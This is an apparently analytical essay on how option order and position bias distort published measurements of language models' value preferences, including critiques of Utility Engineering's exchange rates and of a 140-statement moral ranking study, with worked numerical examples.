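The paper also reports that preference scores predicted new choices better when they were fitted to answers averaged over both orders, and calls this strong evidence for the indifference reading. But averaging would also help if position outweighed a weak preference, because combining the two orders would remove that distortion too.

When two options are close, a model should choose the same letter in both orders if it is indifferent, or if position bias outweighs a slight preference. The probability of each letter can help tell these explanations apart. Suppose GPT-4o gives the same letter in both orders for every sum from $2,000 to $8,000. If it is indifferent throughout that range, the probability of "A" should stay about the same. If position bias is outweighing a preference, the probability should change with the sum even though the answer doesn't.

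| Sum offered | Preference for the money, in log-odds | Probability of "A" when the money is A | Probability of "A" when the car is A |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | −2 | 73% | 99% |
| $5,000 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| $8,000 | 2 | 99% | 73% |

These numbers are invented, on the assumption that being option A adds 3 to the log-odds. The model's most likely answer is "A" in all six cases, but the probabilities show a preference that changes from the car to the money. A researcher can run this test on any model whose provider reveals token probabilities. For other models, the researcher can estimate the probabilities less precisely by sampling repeated answers at a temperature above zero.

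Evidence suggests that a locked answer often hides a weak preference. Raising the temperature revealed such preferences in most of the paint-colour tests by Yin and colleagues. Opus 4.8 also made much firmer choices through the API than through the client program. If its locked dilemmas had all been true ties, they should have stayed near 50% through the API. But the client's instructions may have changed the model's preferences as well as its use of letters, so this doesn't rule out indifference in the original setting.

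### Letting the model answer with a tie

A more direct test is to repeat the locked pairs with a third answer, such as "no preference".

| Answers when a tie is allowed | Likely explanation of the lock |
|---|---|
| "No preference" in both orders | indifference, or reluctance to choose |
| The same value in both orders | a preference that the forced choice hid |
| The same letter in both orders | position or label bias |

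The tie option also has a letter and a position, so the researcher has to move it around like the other options. The test also needs some pairs with an obvious answer, such as honesty and cruelty, because some models choose neutral answers almost every time. In *Mind the Gap*, which allowed "equal preference" and "depends", Qwen 3 8B mostly answered "depends" when comparing values in the abstract, and some Mistral models gave neutral answers to nearly all of the concrete dilemmas. If a model answers "no preference" for honesty and cruelty, then the same answer for honesty and kindness is not evidence of indifference.

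"Equal" and "depends" should be separate options. A model that answers "equal" rates the two values the same, while one that answers "depends" may have strong preferences that vary with the situation. Treating both as a 50% preference would lose that difference. *Mind the Gap* doesn't report whether the pairs that receive neutral answers are the same ones whose answers are fixed by position under forced choice, and Won and colleagues didn't allow ties. Testing the same pairs with and without neutral options would show whether they are.

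Refusals can provide similar information when a prompt has no tie option. Some of Opus's refusals over the API included the objection that a single letter would distort a judgment that depended on the situation. This is close to answering "depends", and a study loses that information if it discards refusals. Counting refusals as choices is worse. Won and colleagues' first parser counted any "A" or "B" in the text as a choice. On a dilemma between pleasure and discipline, 26 of Haiku's 40 responses were refusals or hedges, such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". The parser took letters from them, and the dilemma looked locked. The lock disappeared under a stricter rule that accepted only responses beginning with the letter.

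### Careless answers in human rankings

Survey researchers have a similar problem with people who answer without reading. In *Addressing Measurement Errors in Ranking Questions for the Social Sciences*, Atsusaka and Kim (2025) asked 542 Americans to rank four blank options, and 57.9% ranked them in the order listed. Someone who does this on a real question produces a complete ranking unrelated to their preferences.

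Randomising the order of the items makes the effect of such answers predictable, though it doesn't remove them. In a survey of four values, a careless respondent who always returns the list as printed ranks honesty first only when the survey lists it first, which is a quarter of the time. The same is true of any other careless pattern, such as reversing the list. Over many respondents, each of the 24 possible rankings receives an equal share of the careless answers.

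This uniform noise pulls every result towards what an indifferent population would give. If a share *a* of respondents answer attentively, then

observed first-place share = *a* × (share among attentive respondents) + (1 − *a*) × 1/4.

Adding respondents makes the observed share more precise but doesn't remove its bias towards 25%. To correct for that bias, the researcher needs an estimate of *a*.

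Atsusaka and Kim obtain one from an anchor question, a ranking question with a known correct answer that they place next to the main one. Theirs asked people to rank a household, a neighbourhood, a city or town, and a state by size. They assume that everyone who pays attention gets this right and that a careless person gets it right one time in 24. If *c* is the share of correct answers, then

*a* = (*c* − 1/24) / (1 − 1/24).

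Suppose 70% answer the anchor question correctly. Then *a* is (0.700 − 0.042) / 0.958, or 68.7%. If 45% of all respondents put honesty first on the main question, the corrected share is

(0.45 − 0.313 × 0.25) / 0.687 = 0.54.

So 54% of the attentive respondents put honesty first, and carelessness had hidden 9 percentage points of that.

The result depends heavily on the choice of anchor. In the survey by Atsusaka and Kim, 69.7% of people ranked the communities correctly, which implies that 31.6% answered carelessly. When the anchor task was to put four items in alphabetical order, only 43.9% were correct, which implies that 58.5% were careless. The researchers suspect that some people thought this was a trick question and chose not to answer it properly. Using the alphabetical anchor in the honesty example would raise the corrected share from 54% to 73%.

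For this reason, they recommend an anchor that resembles the main question in topic, length and format, and advise testing it first. They generally prefer an anchor that is slightly too easy, because it corrects too little and is less likely to create a strong preference that doesn't exist.

### Why an anchor question misleads with models

The correction assumes that careless answers are equally common on the anchor and main questions. This is plausible for people who answer two similar questions in a row, since the same tiredness or impatience affects both answers. A language model's tendency to follow position depends much more on the question. In the investment choices that Buchanan and Foster studied, position never decided the answer when one option was plainly better, but it decided 42% of the closest choices.

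*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) found a similar pattern in longer lists. Models sorted texts into one of up to 20 categories, with the categories in their original order and then shuffled. They also rated each category separately, so list order could not affect those ratings. When shuffling changed a model's answer, the model usually switched between the few categories it had rated highest.

An anchor about the sizes of households and states has a clear answer, so a capable model will probably get it right in every order. With *c* at 100%, *a* is also 100%, and the formula makes no correction. Yet position might still decide half of that model's comparisons between honesty and kindness. A harder anchor could cause the opposite error. If the model often gets it wrong because it lacks the knowledge, the formula counts those mistakes as carelessness and exaggerates the preferences on the main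 question. The anchor would have to be exactly as hard for the model to decide as the question about values, and the researcher can't know how hard that is before measuring it.

The correction also assumes that careless answers are unrelated to preferences. A person who doesn't read the question may still have strong views about honesty, so it makes sense to estimate preferences from attentive answers alone. But a model gives position-fixed answers mostly where its preferences are weak. If it is indifferent in those cases, the uncorrected 45% already describes its preferences, and raising it to 54% would make them look stronger than they are.

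This correction is less necessary for models than for people, because a researcher can ask a model the main question again in the other order. Someone who has just ranked four values will remember the answer, but a model in a fresh conversation has no record of it.

Like the probe questions discussed earlier, anchors can still show whether a model reads its options at all, as long as they use the same client and settings as the main question. If the model answers "B" in both option orders when asked whether a household or a state is larger, the researcher should fix the setup before asking about honesty.

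## Checking a published value ranking for order effects

Readers usually can't rerun the models behind a published ranking, but they can often tell from the methods and a few reported numbers how much presentation order could have affected it. Four questions cover most of what they need to know.

1. In which orders did the model see the items, and did the letters or numbers next to them change too?
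2. How did the researchers combine the answers from different orders, and did they publish results for each order?
3. How much do the answers vary when the prompt stays the same?
4. What happened to the close calls when the order changed?

The replication of political science studies in *JEV versus LLMs* is a good example of how to report order effects. The model judged every pair in both orders, and the paper reports the flip rates given earlier, both for identical repeats and for swapped statements. Scores calculated separately from each order correlate at 0.982, so order decides some pairs but hardly changes the overall scale. An average lean can't replace a flip rate, because the model's probabilities leaned towards the second statement by 0.036 in the first study and only 0.003 in the second, although almost the same share of pairs flipped.

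Publishing results for each order lets others correct for order effects. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses another group's data on how often language models choose text that a language model wrote. In the runs that recorded list order, the share of choices that went to the first text ranged from 11% to 92%. Excluding the items decided by position changed the result for a given writer and judge by 14.5 percentage points on average, and by 42.4 at most.

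In the raw data, Llama 3.1 70B seemed to favour its own product descriptions 19.5 points less than those of other models. Among items where it made the same choice in both orders, it favoured its own 1.9 points more. Position had decided 72% of the items with Llama's own descriptions and 26% of the others, and each item decided by position moves the raw result towards 50%. Keeping only the consistent items selects for firmer preferences, which makes the typical preference look stronger than it is.

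### Two orders pooled into one number

*Utility Engineering* measured the preferences of 23 models among 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. It concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models get larger. It also calculated exchange rates between goods, and reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

The first two questions mostly have clear answers. *Utility Engineering* pooled the counts from both orders of each sampled pair, then fitted a Thurstone model to the pooled answers. A later version of the paper, published at the NeurIPS 2025 machine learning conference, specifies ten answers per order, or 20 per pair.

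The paper tests whether the utilities stay similar when it changes the prompt's language, its syntax, the framing of the question, or the option labels, or when it puts a long software engineering log before the question. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated in all five tests. None of the tests changes the order of the options.

These checks would probably not reveal an order effect indirectly either, if each version pools both orders as the standard procedure does. If a model always picks the first option when two outcomes are close, each outcome in those pairs is chosen 50% of the time, whether the labels are A and B or Red and Blue. The two sets of utilities therefore match despite the order effect.

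Order does vary in the appendix on indifference discussed earlier. Averaging over both orders improved the predictions there, so order clearly affected the answers. But the paper doesn't report how often swapping the order changed a model's choice, or how well utilities from one order match those from the other.

GPT-4o's pooled answers favoured one option or the other with a published average confidence of 90.3%. A pair decided entirely by position would come out at 50%, so even if every other pair came out at 100%, position could have entirely decided no more than about 19% of the pairs. More pairs could depend on order to a smaller degree.

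The later version also adds a noise baseline, a simulated model that answers A or B at random. Its average confidence is 58.7%, almost exactly what 20 coin tosses per pair should produce, and its fitted utilities predict 50.3% of held-out choices, compared with 92.0% for GPT-4o's. This shows that GPT-4o's answers aren't mostly random, but it doesn't show how much order affects them. To measure that, the researchers would have to compare repeated answers to a pair in one order with answers to the same pair in the other order.

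### What querying the closest pairs does

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and the main experiments used 8,965 of them, about 7%. The procedure first fits utilities to 500 random pairs, then repeatedly adds pairs and refits. Each new batch comes from pairs that are among the closest 10% in estimated utility and whose outcomes have had few comparisons so far. These limits are loosened if too few pairs qualify.

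Sampling mostly closely matched pairs saves model calls, because a lopsided pair adds little information about where its two outcomes rank. It also means that most of the data come from the pairs in which position is most likely to decide the answer.

Pooling still preserves the direction of each preference, because every pair appears equally often in both orders and a lean towards either position cancels within the pair, even if the lean differs between pairs. But pooling makes preferences look weaker, and close ones shrink the most proportionally. Suppose eleven outcomes are each 0.5 apart in log-odds, which puts the top and bottom 5 apart, and the position effect β is 1.67, as in the earlier worked example. The pooled gap between neighbours is only 0.27, or 2.7 over the ten steps, while a direct comparison of the top and bottom outcomes would give a gap of 4.0. Utilities fitted mainly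 to close pairs can therefore understate long distances more than utilities fitted to random pairs.

Shrinkage doesn't change a ranking, and it doesn't change an exchange rate either if every gap shrinks by the same factor. To calculate exchange rates, the researchers fitted a curve for each good,

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*,

where *N* is the quantity, such as the number of lives saved. If two countries have the same *a*, the number of lives in one that equals a single life in the other is e^(difference in *b* / *a*). Shrinking all the utilities by half would halve both the difference in *b* and *a* itself, and leave the result as it was.

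The problem arises if the gaps shrink unevenly. That could happen if position affects some outcomes more than others, as it did with the good and poor options that Yin and colleagues tested. An exchange rate of ten to one is e raised to a ratio of about 2.3. If uneven shrinkage changed that ratio by 20% in either direction, the exchange rate would be 6.3 or 15.8 instead of 10, though the ranking of the two countries would stay the same.

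An exchange rate is also a point of indifference, where position lock is most common. GPT-4o's choices between a car and a sum of money, described earlier, place the car's value only between $1,000 and $10,000. That tenfold range is as wide as the reported difference between American and Japanese lives. Testing more quantities narrows the range, but only if the model's answers near the point of indifference still depend partly on the options. The paper's estimates of how models discount future money have the same weakness because they rest on points of indifference too.

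### The researchers' defence and later tests

Besides interpreting position lock as indifference, the later version of *Utility Engineering* argues that order effects don't make preferences unsuitable for this kind of analysis, and that all that matters is whether the utilities predict choices accurately after averaging. It also reports that order effects become rare in larger models and usually have the same direction across a model's low-confidence pairs. GPT-4o leans towards A in those pairs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leans towards B.

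This is a good defence of the rankings' broad structure, because position alone could not produce utilities that predict 92% of GPT-4o's pooled choices. It is weaker for close calls, because the researchers measure accuracy on randomly drawn pairs, and most of these contain options that are far apart in the ranking. Utilities that predicted every choice between distant options correctly, but did no better than chance on the closest 16% of pairs, would also score 92%.

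Coherence may appear to grow with scale partly because position effects fade as models grow, and not because preferences form. A locked pair lowers the model's average confidence and leaves no clear winner for the utilities to predict, and the researchers found such pairs more often in smaller models. Smaller models may have had preferences similar to those of larger models, but hidden by position effects. Refitting every model with a position term would show how much of the trend remains.

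Later work supports the method on easy comparisons. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), researchers elicited utilities for saving different numbers of people or animals, again presenting each sampled pair in both orders. Saving more members of the same religion, species or country should have a higher utility. The correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility averaged 0.9998 over 21 combinations of model and subject, and never fell below 0.9979. Pooled answers can therefore recover an obvious ranking almost perfectly. The test doesn't cover comparisons between countries or religions, which have no obvious ranking and determine the exchange rates. The researchers also counted each unreadable answer as half a vote for each option, which makes a refusal look like indifference.

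The exchange rates have held up less well. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared answers about the same countries with and without a neutral option. A four-point scale with no neutral point produced a hierarchy of countries, but the scores were more uniform when the model could answer neutrally. Weak preferences would produce this pattern. The result doesn't prove that the model has no preference between countries, because some models choose neutral answers whenever they can.

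Reasoning also seems to matter. An online discussion from October 2025, *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, quotes Mantas Mazeika, lead author of *Utility Engineering*, as writing that the exchange rates move much closer to 1 when models reason before answering. A participant took this to mean that the whole effect disappears, but Mazeika didn't go that far. Context matters too, although the software engineering logs hardly changed the utilities. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* reports that models' preferences between countries shift with the deployment setting.

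A reader can therefore be fairly confident that GPT-4o's pooled choices separate outcomes that are far apart in its ranking. The order of outcomes ranked close together and the exact exchange rates are much less certain. The ten-to-one figure is best read as an estimate for one prompt, which the model answered without reasoning.

### A ranking of 140 statements in an unstated order

Zheng and colleagues also had 35 people sort the 140 moral statements into the same nine groups as in the models' rankings. The researchers do not report the order in which the models saw the statements, or whether that order changed between runs. The first question on the list therefore has no answer, which limits what the reported repeats can show.

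The perfect repeats of two Qwen3 models and the inconsistent ones of GPT-5.1 both have different explanations depending on the missing detail.

| Correlation between repeats | If the order never changed | If every run had a new order |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (two Qwen3 models) | a stable ranking or a copied list | a stable ranking or one sorted by statement number |
| 0.48 (GPT-5.1) | randomness, with any order effect hidden | randomness, order effects or both |

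More repeats in a fixed order can't show whether a model is copying the list or has firm priorities, as with the four values that came back in the same order fifty times. GPT-5.1's low correlation at least shows that it wasn't simply copying a fixed list.

The statement numbers are a second possible source of bias. Each statement has an identifier from S001 to S140, and the model returns only these identifiers, so it could answer by listing them in numerical order. Shuffling the statements would not expose this if each one kept its number, since the model could still put the numbers in order. The researcher would also have to renumber the statements for each run.

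A correlation of 1.00 is also weak evidence that closely ranked statements keep their order. If the 140 statements formed 70 neighbouring pairs and the statements in every pair swapped places between two runs, Spearman's correlation would still be 0.9997, which rounds to 1.00.

### Why a copied list could look like a set of values

The published list groups the statements by theme in blocks of about 20. The first block is mostly about caring for people and protecting them from harm, followed by fairness, loyalty, authority and social order, personal freedom, and cooperation and property. The last block is mostly about the environment, purity, ritual and respect for shared spaces. Because of this grouping, a copied ranking might look meaningful, whereas it would probably look like nonsense if the statements were in random order.

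The top two of the nine groups hold 8 and 12 statements, and so do the bottom two. If a model returned the list in numerical order, the whole first block would be at the top and the whole last block at the bottom. Preventing suffering would then appear to be the model's highest priority and purity and tradition its lowest, and a reader could easily accept that as the model's moral outlook.

Individual statements would be more revealing. Statement 7 praises working hard to become rich and influential, as long as this does not seriously harm others. Statement 137 calls for protecting children from sexually explicit or degrading material. A ranking that copied the numerical order would place statement 7 among the eight highest priorities and statement 137 among the eight lowest. If a model returned both placements, its ranking would be suspect, particularly if the surrounding statements were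 also in numerical order.

The comparison with people does not rule out copying either. Zheng and colleagues summarised the human rankings as three typical viewpoints and calculated how well each model's average ranking correlated with the closest one. The median correlation over all models and temperatures was 0.143. The numerical order of the statements correlates with one of the viewpoints at about 0.13, while a random ranking would typically reach about 0.07 with the closest of the three. A typical match with the human viewpoints is therefore about as close as a copied list would achieve, although this does not show that any model copied the list.

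### Which of the study's conclusions depend on the order

The reported priorities of individual models are the most vulnerable to order effects, especially those of the two Qwen3 models, because their perfect repeatability looks like strong evidence of stable values. Comparisons between models are also vulnerable, since one model may follow the list order more closely than another.

The study's main measures of agreement with people have a further weakness. Zheng and colleagues use the variation between a model's repeated rankings to map how it relates the statements to one another, so the Qwen3 models that repeated the same ranking have no score on these measures. At temperature 0, the three models with the least repeatable rankings, GPT-5.1, GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3, have the three highest scores on one of the two measures. The variation behind these scores came from randomness in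 the answers if the statements were presented in a fixed order, but some of it may have come from order effects if the order changed. Statements that move together between runs could still be related in the model's judgments, but a reader can't interpret the scores without knowing whether the order changed.

Other results do not depend on the order in the models' prompts. The three human viewpoints come from people's own sorting, and they stayed nearly the same when the researchers left out one participant at a time. The study's warning that repeatability differs from agreement with people also holds, and the possibility that the models copied the prompt's order strengthens it. Using the nine groups instead of the exact ranks gave similar alignment scores, so the grouping probably didn't produce those results.

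Zheng and colleagues kept the full request and the returned ranking for every run, so they could do much of this check without calling a model again. Correlating each returned ranking with the order of the statements in the request, and with the statement numbers, would show how closely each model followed the list. If a ranking follows neither, the model did not copy the list. If it follows one of them closely, a single new run with the statements shuffled and renumbered would show whether the ranking depends on the list.
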